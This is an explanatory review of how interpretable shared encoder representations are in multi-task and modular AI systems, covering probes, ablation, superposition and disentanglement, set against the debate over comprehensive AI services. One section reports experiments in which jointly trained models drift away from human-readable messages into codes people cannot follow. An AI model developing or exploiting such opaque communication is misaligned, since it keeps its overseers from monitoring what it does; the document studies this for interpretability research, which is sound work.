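# Interpretability of shared learned representations in multi-task and modular AI systems

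## What is a shared representation, and what does it mean to read one?

A shared representation is a set of numbers that a neural network computes from its input and that several tasks then use. Engineers build AI systems this way because tasks overlap. A program that translates a message and a program that flags it as abusive both depend on what the message means, and training each from scratch to extract that meaning is wasteful. But anyone who wants to understand or restrict one of the programs then has to deal with numbers that training also shaped for the other. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute and how, including whether people can make sense of such numbers.

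Suppose a company runs three language services: an abuse classifier that flags threatening messages, a keyboard corrector that repairs typing errors, and a translator. All three use the same language encoder. A message enters the encoder as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer recombines the numbers from the layer below, using weights learned in training. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, also called a representation, which is a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each service has its own head on top of the encoder. The classifier's head turns the vectors into a single probability, the corrector's into a ranking of replacement words, and the translator's into a sentence in another language.

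Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers, so researchers talk about features, which are properties of the input that the network encodes, such as the message being in French or containing a threat. They usually model a feature as a direction in the space of possible vectors, and take the property to be more strongly present the further a hidden state lies along that direction. The company can also change the encoder later by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller and narrower set of examples. If it does this to improve the abuse classifier, the corrector and the translator will receive different vectors too.

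### One encoder, many tasks

The classic statement of the idea is nearly thirty years old. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained single networks with one hidden layer and a separate output for each task. In modern notation,

$$y_t = g_t(h(x)),$$

where $x$ is the input, $h$ is the shared encoder, and $g_t$ is the head that produces the output $y_t$ for task $t$. Each head learns only from the errors on its own task. The encoder learns from the sum of all of them, because training passes every task's error signal back through the same $h$.

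Training a network on related tasks together often helps. In one of Caruana's experiments, a network predicted steering direction from a simulated image of a road. Adding eight related tasks, such as locating the edges of the road, cut the steering error by about 16% compared with the best network that learned steering alone. Caruana then shuffled the labels for the extra tasks at random among the training examples. The advantage disappeared, so it had come from the information in those labels rather than from having more outputs.

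He also trained one network with 64 hidden units on 120 artificial functions and measured how sensitive each output was to each unit. Functions that had more variables in common shared more units, while functions with none in common tended to rely on different ones. Sharing was therefore a matter of degree, even in a network this small. In an experiment that bears more directly on interpretation, he designed a task that a network trained on it alone was equally likely to solve in either of two ways. When he added a companion task that could have used one of those solutions but strongly favoured a third, the network usually solved the original task with the solution that the companion could not use. The companion task had changed the representation used for the original task, even though the two ended up sharing no solution.

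Caruana lists intelligibility among the possible aims of transferring knowledge between tasks, but writes that his paper is concerned only with accuracy. This matters because, under the formula, training rewards any $h$ from which the heads can compute the right answers and gives no extra reward for one that people could follow.

In Caruana's design, every head receives the same vector, but sharing is less strict in current systems. Many services now run on one large base model and differ only in their prompts, the written instructions that precede the user's text. These services share all their weights, but the same message produces different hidden states in each one because the instructions are part of the input. Others use adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train for one task while the base model stays fixed. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few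 of many sub-networks, and two services may have only some of these in common. Some systems pass hidden states between models, which can then share vectors without sharing weights.

### Where the worry comes from

The concern about reading such vectors comes from the debate over what advanced AI will look like. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected a growing collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones, and argued against picturing advanced AI as one all-purpose agent. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. Even superhuman translation counts as a service. According to Shah, part of the safety case is that services communicate through clearly defined channels, so people can follow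 the system as a whole even where each service is opaque.

Drexler wrote of deep learning that "opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception". His argument relies on limiting the information each system receives, and does not assume that anyone can read the system's internals. A system cannot pass on information it never received in training or in use, and neither can its components, whatever code they use among themselves. A system will also lack skills far from its task, so a translation system will not be able to steer a vehicle.

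A shared encoder weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. The bound on information still holds, but it now applies to the company's three services as a group. The keyboard corrector uses vectors that training has shaped to reveal threats, and a skill far removed from correcting typing errors can be close to the encoder's combined task. Sharing a component is consistent with Drexler's picture, since he lists language understanding among the stable, well-tested components that developers could reuse. The problem arises when the component is unstable because every service that uses it keeps adjusting it.

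The LessWrong user jvmncs, commenting on Shah's summary, proposed letting services train one another. In the commenter's example, a language model feeds several text classifiers, a keyboard corrector and a translator. Each would use the model's representation and send back its own error signal, improving the representation for all of them. This would create a spectrum between strictly separate services and a single system trained end to end. Shah broadly agreed but replied that the main issue would be opacity. He expected the representation to become "more and more specialized between the various services", more integrated across them and less interpretable to humans.

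Shah offered no mechanism or measurements to support this prediction, and its parts are hard to reconcile, because a representation that specialises by service should split into separate pieces, which integration should prevent. Perhaps he meant that the encoder would develop a code suited only to this particular group of services. Another commenter in the thread, lemonhope, suggested measuring how much tasks overlap by connecting the internal layers of two networks that do different things, continuing training, and seeing how large the connecting weights grow. This could test, for example, whether the processing inside a network that plays *Mario* is useful for translating Greek.

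Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) gives the best-known explanation of why developers would accept opaque representations. Ngo accepts that advanced AI may consist of modules, but he argues that requiring people to specify the modules' roles and interfaces, or even to understand them, "will be very uncompetitive" compared with letting the system learn its own. He points out that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on the simpler tasks of the day, and that learned representations were outperforming those that people designed. He thinks this is because we do not know what the best cognitive structures look like. He adds that people use the same faculties for most of what they do, so merging services that need similar faculties would be more efficient.

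Ngo's argument is about constraints that developers impose before or during training. It leaves open whether people can interpret an unconstrained representation after training, and he does not estimate the size of the penalty for readable interfaces.

By 2023 the question was much less hypothetical. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) pointed out that Drexler's report on "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) came out two months before GPT-2 and did not discuss foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. As Barnett had understood the report, developers would train a new model for each task, which is wasteful when training is expensive. In his invented example, a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation of it costs $1 billion, so nobody would spend $1 trillion on every task separately. He also noted that faults in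 a base model may carry over to everything built on it. In the comments on the post, one participant granted that Drexler had probably exaggerated how transparent a system of services would be.

So jvmncs's example now resembles ordinary practice in that many services rely on one learned representation. But a company that only writes prompts for a fixed base model sends no error signal back to it, and Shah's prediction was about services that do send one.

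### What "readable" can mean

Shah did not say which test would show that the representation had become less interpretable. Researchers use several, and the same vector can pass one and fail another.

The least demanding asks whether someone can recover a given property from the hidden state. The standard tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from the vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives as an influential early example the work of Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 fitted simple classifiers to the intermediate layers of networks while leaving the networks themselves alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes a linear probe as

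$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. To probe the company's encoder for the language of a message, a researcher would run labelled messages through it, fit the probe to the resulting vectors, and check its predictions on messages it had not seen. Drexler had something similar in mind when he suggested monitoring an opaque representation by training another system to extract a particular kind of information from it. He added the condition that the representation must not be adversarially opaque.

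A probe may fail because the information is absent or because the probe is too simple to find it. A high score can also mislead. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising individual words, which is why researchers compare it with a control probe that has to learn random labels for the same words. Probes can also differ in how accurately they recover the same information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, across several languages.

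The larger problem is that a probe can find a property in a representation even if the network does not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, observes that researchers have often taken good probe performance as a sign of "readability". That interpretation is generous, because in the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), networks encoded properties that their task did not require. Probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded such unneeded properties to a lesser extent.

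A shared encoder gives a further reason to expect a gap between what a probe can decode and what a task head uses. The language of a message may be easy to decode because translation requires it. The abuse classifier receives the same vector, so the probe will succeed there whether or not the classifier's head uses the language. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that language identity is often linearly decodable in multilingual models, but warns that this does not establish that a model uses it when producing text.

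To test for use, researchers intervene. Ablation means removing a unit, a weight or a set of directions and seeing which functions suffer. For a single direction $v$ of length one, the operation is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v,$$

which deletes whatever part of the hidden state lies along $v$ and leaves the rest untouched. Elazar and colleagues, whose method *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes, used a probe to find the direction for a property, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed. With three services the measurement has to happen three times, once through each head, because a direction can be vital to the translator and irrelevant to the corrector.

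Probing and ablation can give different results in practice. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) probed the 4,096-number hidden states of Chameleon-7B to tell different tasks apart. The probe scored at its ceiling in every layer, apparently because the wording of the tasks revealed which was which. Intervening had its strongest effect at layer 5, but the probe's scores did not single out that layer. In a second model, BAGEL, the probe succeeded only in certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

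Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that classifies statements as true or false. They decomposed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They then ablated different groups of features and checked that the probed model remained coherent. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were not reliably the ones that drove the probed model's behaviour. Adding information about how the features activate recovered many more of the features that did, but the team still needed the ablations to tell which features drove behaviour.

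Ablation results can also mislead. Removing a direction may leave the output unchanged because the network holds the same information in a second direction, or it may change the output a lot simply because the altered vector is unlike any the head received in training.

An auditor might also want an account of everything the vector contains, which is much harder to get than either of these. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The full dictionary reproduced 99.7% of the variance in the hidden state at the end of the sentence, but the fifteen features that the researchers had interpreted as carrying information about names reproduced only 30.7%. The rest lay in hundreds of features to which they had assigned no role. A near-perfect reconstruction can therefore leave most of the variance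 unexplained. The researchers were looking only for names, so 30.7% is not a limit on how much people could interpret.

Even the reconstruction is incomplete, and researchers call the missing part "dark matter". Published percentages for it cannot be compared directly because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns, they measure different things. Some give the share of variance that the dictionary fails to reproduce, some give the share of a traced computation that runs through error terms, and others count the prompts for which researchers found their own explanation satisfying.

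We can ask whether an explanation is complete for one behaviour instead of for the whole vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a test that leaves the variables an explanation mentions unchanged and replaces all the others with values drawn from a baseline distribution. If the behaviour survives, the explanation contains enough to produce it. But the result applies only to the behaviour measured. An explanation of the company's encoder could pass the test for translation while omitting every feature that only the abuse classifier depends on, so the company would have to repeat the test for each service. It would also have to include unusual messages, because an explanation that is sufficient for common cases may omit variables that matter only in rare ones.

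## Why does joint training not keep a representation readable?

Joint training does not reward an encoder for being readable to people, and very different encoders could serve the abuse classifier, the corrector and the translator equally well. The representation can be hard to read because its axes are arbitrary, because the encoder may have more features to store than dimensions, and because the encoder can change its code whenever the heads change with it. A well-chosen probe can work despite arbitrary axes, but the other two problems affect probes as well.

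### Arbitrary axes

Take any invertible matrix $A$, meaning a recombination of the numbers in a vector that a second matrix, $A^{-1}$, exactly reverses. Replace every hidden state $h$ by $Ah$, and replace the weights $W_t$ of every linear head by $W_tA^{-1}$. Then

$$(W_tA^{-1})(Ah) = W_t h$$

for every task $t$, so no output of any service changes. The individual numbers in the vector, however, now mean something else.

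Suppose the hidden state has two neurons. One is active when a message contains a threat and the other when it is in French, and the abuse classifier's head reads only the threat neuron, with weights (1, 0). Now let $A$ rotate the hidden state and the head's weights by 45 degrees. A threat becomes (0.71, 0.71), French becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the weights become (0.71, 0.71). Apart from rounding, the head still returns 1 for a threat and 0 for French, but both neurons now respond to both properties. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that such a rotation loses no information and leaves the two features at right angles.

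Adding more heads does not help, because each one can compensate with the same $A^{-1}$. Extra tasks may still separate the underlying factors, as a theorem in the next section shows, but linear heads cannot assign those factors to particular neurons.

How much this matters depends on how the representation is read. A linear probe is itself a linear head, so a researcher can refit it after the change and lose nothing, but one who had labelled individual neurons has to relabel them. Ablation is also affected, because it relies on dot products, which a general $A$ changes. Suppose $A$ leaves the threat direction at (1, 0) but moves French from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Before the change, removing the threat direction from a French message did nothing. Afterwards, it removes part of the vector, and the classifier's output for that message falls from 0 to −1. Two encoders that behave identically can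 therefore give different ablation results. Pure rotations do not cause this problem because they preserve dot products.

Real networks have this freedom only in some places. An encoder can absorb $A$ if its last step is a matrix multiplication. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that with two linear layers, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by a matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. But most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Mixing two neurons before a ReLU is not the same as mixing them afterwards, so the next layer cannot in general reverse the change. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only linear changes that carry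 through a ReLU layer are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, which leaves a readable neuron readable. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports a similar restriction to reordering and rescaling for two other common functions, GELU and the sigmoid.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in its design makes the axes special. The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers have one, but word embeddings and the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) do not. Task heads attached to the residual stream therefore receive vectors whose axes have no special status in the architecture.

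The training method can favour some axes over others even though the loss does not. Adam, a common method for adjusting weights, scales each weight's step according to an estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, and this estimate depends on the choice of axes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. Under plain gradient descent, the two copies remained indistinguishable. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training there was a relative difference of 56% between the products of their query and key weights, which determine how tokens attend to one another. Singh did not test whether the axes that Adam favours are easier for people to interpret.

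Nonlinearities limit how much a network's hidden representation can change without changing its function, but spare neurons restore some of that freedom. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function exactly. They proved that these changes affect the hidden vectors only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing those steps. The simplest example is adding a neuron that the output ignores, which leaves the function unchanged but alters how similar the hidden vectors for two inputs look. The team also constructed pairs of small ReLU networks that solved the XOR problem (deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on). The networks in each pair computed exactly the same function,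 but the patterns of similarity between their hidden vectors were almost uncorrelated. Under conditions stated in the paper, choosing the smallest weights that implement the function removes this ambiguity.

In a shared encoder, the translator may need neurons that the abuse classifier does not use, so many neurons can be irrelevant to one service even if none are wasted overall. Two messages could then have very similar vectors, mainly because both are in French, even though the classifier treats them quite differently.

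### More features than dimensions

An encoder can also store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. No rotation can then line up each feature with its own neuron, as one could if arbitrary axes were the only difficulty. Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its present form, though they acknowledge earlier speculation along the same lines. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

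Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let the features be a threat, French and a typing error, and give them the directions

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the active features. The reading for feature $i$ is the dot product of the hidden state with $w_i$, passed through a ReLU. For a message that contains only a threat, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reading is exactly right. If the threat is in French, two features are active, and each dot product is the sum of 1 from the feature itself and −0.5 from the other.

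| Active features | Hidden state | Readings for threat, French, typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Threat and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each feature is active in 5% of messages, independently of the others. Then a message that contains a threat also contains at least one of the other two features with probability $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. The threat reading is therefore too low for 9.75% of threatening messages and exact for the rest.

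Training will usually produce the shared arrangement despite that error. If the encoder instead gave the threat and French a dimension each and always treated typing errors as absent, its average squared error would be 0.05 per message, compared with about 0.004 for sharing. Sharing has the lower error because the features are rare. If each feature were active in half of all messages, dropping one would be better.

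The representation is harder to read either way. The first neuron takes the value 1 for a threat and −0.5 for French or a typing error, so it is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. The second is 0 for a threat and has opposite signs for the other two. No choice of coordinates gives each of the three features its own neuron, because there are only two neurons.

Much of the information still survives in the vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to encode red, green and blue. A dark red then gets the same vector as a medium salmon that contains all three, but the vector determines the colour uniquely if at most two of the primaries are present. The two readings of 0.5 in the example are therefore a defect of the readout that a better decoder could correct. But when all three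 features are active at full strength, the vector is the same as for an empty message, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

A linear probe handles overlapping directions less well because it has no ReLU to remove the negative values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* analyzes two independent features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout approaches a perfect score as they become rarer. So a poor probe score on the company's encoder may only mean that the probe is too simple.

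How much room does each feature get? *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the limited number of dimensions as a budget that features compete for. The measure it uses is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

which equals 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others. Each direction in the triangle has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total can never exceed that number. In the paper's toy model, the most important features get a full dimension, the least important get none, and those in between can share. In the company's encoder, importance would depend on the combined losses of the three services. Adding a fourth service without widening the encoder could therefore push some features that the classifier needs into tighter sharing with others, quite apart from any conflict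 between the services' gradients, which a later section covers.

Recent theory suggests that the number of features active at once is a tighter constraint than the total number stored. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when a ReLU readout can identify which features are active, without having to recover their exact strengths. For suitably arranged directions in $d$ dimensions, they can guarantee this for every combination of up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ features. Making the layer a hundred times wider would raise that number only about tenfold. If features activate at random and the readout need only succeed with high probability, the limit rises to about $d/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of features stored. This matters for sharing because one message can activate features for all three services at once. An encoder for the abuse classifier alone could discard the verb tenses and spelling mistakes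 that a shared encoder has to represent along with the threat.

Some of this sharing is worth keeping. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish features that share dimensions merely because they rarely occur together from features that share them because they are related. The days of the week are their example of related features, and the arrangement of these features can encode the order of the days. A method that treats each day as an independent feature loses this information. They also prove that in toy models whose capacity is fully used, features form groups that occupy separate subspaces and interfere only within their own group. The proof does not show that these groups would match the company's services.

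Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Before training, the weights are random, and a neuron may happen to be the best match for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both connections. Such coincidences are hard to avoid. If 256 features each start out best matched to a random one of 4,096 neurons, on average about eight of the 32,640 pairs of features will start on the same neuron. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Lecomte et al. establish this mechanism in simplified settings and also observe it in trained models, but the fact that a neuron is polysemantic is not enough to determine the cause.

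It is also possible to overcount the concepts a neuron responds to, because it can appear to respond to several when the inputs merely share a word (*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, 2026). For example, a neuron that is active for "shoot" in both threats and messages about photography may be responding to the word itself.

If coincidence and training pressure can produce polysemantic neurons, a wider encoder may not be much easier to read. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this in small language models trained on children's stories. For each model, they took 100 neurons, had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts that activated each one, and measured how well the description predicted the neuron's activity on new examples. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary model scored 0.605, and those in an ordinary model with eight times as many neurons per layer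 scored 0.667, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Neurons in a model of the larger width that allowed only eight active neurons per layer at a time scored 0.866. The researchers then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. The models had five layers and were trained with a single random seed, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but in this experiment limiting activity made neurons far more readable than adding neurons did. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section examines, apply a similar limit after training.

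### Encoder and heads adapt to each other

So far the code has been fixed, and the question has been whether someone could decipher it. Under joint training it can also move. Written out, the summed error that trains the company's encoder is

$$\sum_t L_t\big(g_t(h(x)),\,y_t\big),$$

where $y_t$ is now the correct answer for task $t$ and $L_t$ is the penalty for missing it. The hidden state $h(x)$ enters this sum only through the heads $g_t$. If the encoder starts to represent threats differently and the heads adjust to match, the penalty stays the same. A person who had learned the old code gets no such adjustment.

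The clearest experiments on this use models that exchange words, because we know what a readable message in words looks like. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected a model that translated French into English to one that translated that English into German. Both models had first learned to translate from TED talks. The researchers then trained them together on image captions and rewarded the first model according to the probability that the second assigned to the correct German. Neither model saw the correct English during this stage. To check whether the messages were still good English translations, the researchers compared them with the correct English using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

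| What Lee and colleagues trained | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model, after the TED talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| The second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded for the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for plausible English and for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

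Rewarding success alone improved the German by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. Little of that improvement came from the drift, since training only the second model achieved about three quarters of it and left the English unchanged. When the researchers added rewards that kept the messages closer to English (the last two rows), the German also improved. Ngo expected that people's demands on how modules communicate would make a system uncompetitive, but here a demand of roughly that kind improved the results. However, the added rewards came from models trained on extra English text and images, so that extra data may explain some of the improvement.

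A reward for plausible English cannot guarantee that people will understand the message. Lee and colleagues point out that a fluent sentence about democracy would earn the reward even if the intended message concerned two elephants and a lion, which is why they added the images. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, describes a subtler failure called pragmatic drift, in which the speaker and listener adapt to each other until the speaker relies on an interpretation that a human reader would not share. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) estimates this drift by comparing how often a jointly trained listener and a human listener identify what a message refers to. In the extreme case, the trained listener is almost always right while people do no better than chance. How far a code drifts depends on which parts of the system training can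 change. When reinforcement learning changed only the component that reranked captions, people succeeded 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%.

These results support only part of Shah's prediction about shared encoders. They confirm that two components trained for joint success can stop using a code that people understand, even when they start with one. But hidden states were never meant for people to read, so they have no initial readability against which to measure a decline like the 15-point drop in BLEU. The experiments also had only one listener, whereas any change in the code of the company's encoder has to work for all three of its heads.

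That last difference would matter most if the company froze one of the heads. The encoder can change its axes arbitrarily only if every head adjusts to match, and a frozen head cannot. But a frozen head constrains the encoder only in the directions that head reads. A linear abuse classifier with one output reads a single direction out of perhaps several thousand, so freezing it would leave nearly the whole representation free to change. Freezing the translator's head would probably constrain the encoder much more, because translation depends on far more of the message.

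The company could check for such movement by fitting a probe before a round of joint training and applying it again afterwards. If the old probe fails and a new one succeeds, the information is still there but the code has moved.

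## Does adding tasks make a representation clearer or more tangled?

In small networks trained on data that researchers control, adding tasks has mostly made representations easier to interpret, contrary to Shah's prediction that a representation would become harder to interpret as several services trained it together. Extra tasks tend to separate the factors behind the data, which are the underlying quantities that vary between inputs, such as how hostile a message is. Researchers call a representation disentangled if separate factors lie along roughly orthogonal directions. Whether the factors separate depends on having enough tasks and on how the tasks relate to the factors. Other work has found networks that perform perfectly even though their internal representations are disorganized.

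### Why a good classifier must encode the factors

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that a classifier good enough at enough tasks must represent the factors underlying its inputs. In their setting, each input has a vector $x^*$ of $D$ factors. The classifier receives only noisy measurements of $x^*$, scrambled by a function that may be highly nonlinear but never maps two different measurements to the same value. Each task is a yes-or-no question with a flat boundary, so the answer to task $i$ is yes when $c_i \cdot x^* > b_i$, where $c_i$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and $b_i$ sets the boundary's position. A classifier is optimal if it outputs the correct probability of "yes" for every task, given the measurements so far.

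Suppose there is some noise and the vectors $c_i$ span all $D$ dimensions, which takes at least $D$ tasks. Then the hidden state of any optimal classifier must encode the maximum likelihood estimate of $x^*$, the value that makes the measurements most probable. If the outputs pass through a sigmoid or similar S-shaped function, a linear probe can recover this estimate almost exactly. If the boundaries are random and far outnumber the factors, the directions for different factors also become orthogonal.

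The proof works by turning probabilities into distances. Noise easily carries a point near a boundary across it, so the correct probability there is close to 0.5, and it moves towards 0 or 1 as the point gets further away. With noise of size $\sigma$ and $t$ measurements, the signed distance from boundary $i$ is

$$d_i = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier's output and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the vectors $c_i$, the estimate of the factors is

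$$\mu = (C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top(d + b).$$

Suppose that messages vary in hostility and formality, each on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. There are three tasks, whose boundaries all pass through zero. The first depends only on hostility and has the vector (1, 0), the second depends only on formality and has the vector (0, 1), and the third depends equally on both and has the vector (1, 1)/√2. After one measurement with noise of 0.2, a classifier outputs the probabilities 0.84, 0.31 and 0.64. These correspond to distances of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.071 from the boundaries, and the formula gives back the point (0.2, −0.1).

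A network trained on the third task alone would need to encode only that the two factors add up to 0.1, which is also true of the point (0.4, −0.3). The noise also matters because without it, the correct outputs for both (0.2, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.3) are exactly 1, 0 and 1, so a perfect classifier could treat the two points as identical.

The result about linear probes applies to a shared encoder only if the heads are simple. A sigmoid has nearly the same shape as $\Phi$, so the score that enters it is nearly proportional to the distance from the boundary. If each head is linear up to the sigmoid, the factors are also a linear function of the shared vector. The company's abuse classifier might have a head like this, but its translator has to produce whole sentences, which requires a much more complicated head. The shared vector must still contain whatever information the translator uses, but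 a linear probe might not recover it.

The orthogonality result is similarly limited, since in the paper's formulas it applies only to the task scores. With the example's three tasks, the directions for reading hostility and formality from those scores are about 109 degrees apart, because the third task gives extra weight to the diagonal. With many random boundaries, such imbalances average out. But as the previous section showed, linear heads can compensate for any invertible change to the hidden state. The directions in a hidden layer could therefore meet at other angles without changing any score, so whether they are orthogonal there has to be measured.

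### What trained networks do

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their hidden state with each new measurement, on tasks with two factors that a fixed random network had scrambled. They then froze the trained networks and fitted a linear probe using inputs from three of the four quadrants of the factor space. In the remaining quadrant, the probe explained a median of 96% of the variance in the factors across five networks, compared with 97% for a probe trained on all four quadrants.

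In the recurrent networks, the directions became nearly perpendicular to each other as the number of tasks grew well beyond the number of factors. In transformers built like GPT-2, this happened as soon as there were as many tasks as factors. With more than two factors, both kinds of network did badly when there were fewer tasks than factors. Once there were as many tasks as factors, the transformers were almost perfect, while the recurrent networks often improved more gradually.

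Noise also mattered in practice. A recurrent network trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional map of the factors that the other networks formed. Adding more noise during training lowered classification accuracy to a little over 90% but made the factors easier to recover in unseen quadrants. With enough noise, training on three tasks worked as well as training on twelve with less noise.

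The effect also appears in feedforward networks, which do not accumulate measurements over time. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained such networks on inputs in which five factors had been deliberately tangled. A network trained on one or two tasks discarded most of the information it did not need for the answers. With eight tasks, a linear classifier fitted to a new task on half of the factor space was more than 90% correct on the other half. With nine, a linear regression also explained more than 80% of the variance in the factors' values on the other half. When each task applied to only part of the factor space, the network needed 14 tasks to reach both levels.

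In these experiments, the networks with the fewest tasks were the most specialised, which is hard to reconcile with Shah's expectation that a shared representation would become "more and more specialized".

Johnston and Fusi attribute this to overlap between the tasks. The answers to a hundred linear questions about five factors vary in only about five dimensions, so training can reduce the error on all of them by strengthening the same five-dimensional part of the representation. To test this, they divided the factor space into a grid and randomly assigned "yes" or "no" to each cell. The answers to two such tasks are almost unrelated, and networks trained only on grid tasks did not recover the factors. But a network trained on 15 linear tasks and more than 45 grid tasks still represented the factors clearly, apparently because it handled each grid task with a small, separate addition to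 the representation.

*On the Relationship between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning* (Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues, 2021) tested a design closer to the company's, with one encoder and a separate multi-layer head for each task. The study used three sets of artificial images with known factors, such as position and scale. Each set had ten tasks, made by feeding the true factors through random neural networks, so the tasks were far from linear. On four standard measures of disentanglement, the shared encoders typically scored well above untrained encoders and encoders trained on one task. Giving all ten tasks a single head lowered the scores, but they were still higher than with one task.

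Those four measures are strict because they reward a representation for concentrating each factor in a single coordinate. Maziarka and colleagues did find coordinates that mainly controlled a shape's position or size, although the separation was less clean than in models designed for the purpose. Vafidis and colleagues found that individual neurons responded to both factors even where a linear probe could separate them almost perfectly. Those networks would have looked tangled to someone inspecting them neuron by neuron.

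Maziarka and colleagues also tested whether a disentangled representation improves performance. Heads trained directly on the true factors had the lowest error on two of the image sets and the highest on the third. The study therefore does little to settle whether Ngo was right that readable structure reduces performance.

### Sparse heads can fix the axes

Adding tasks does not determine which axes the encoder uses. In the previous section's example, the rotation changed no outputs, but the abuse classifier's head then needed both neurons instead of one. If training made each head rely on as few neurons as possible, the original and rotated encoders would no longer be equally good.

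Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem to this effect in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. They assume that each task depends on only some of the factors, and that a linear combination of those factors determines the answer. If the tasks are varied enough, fitting them all perfectly determines the representation up to an invertible linear mix. If each head is also limited to no more features than its task needs, each coordinate of the representation matches one factor, and only the order and scale of the coordinates remain arbitrary. The factors do not have to be statistically independent.

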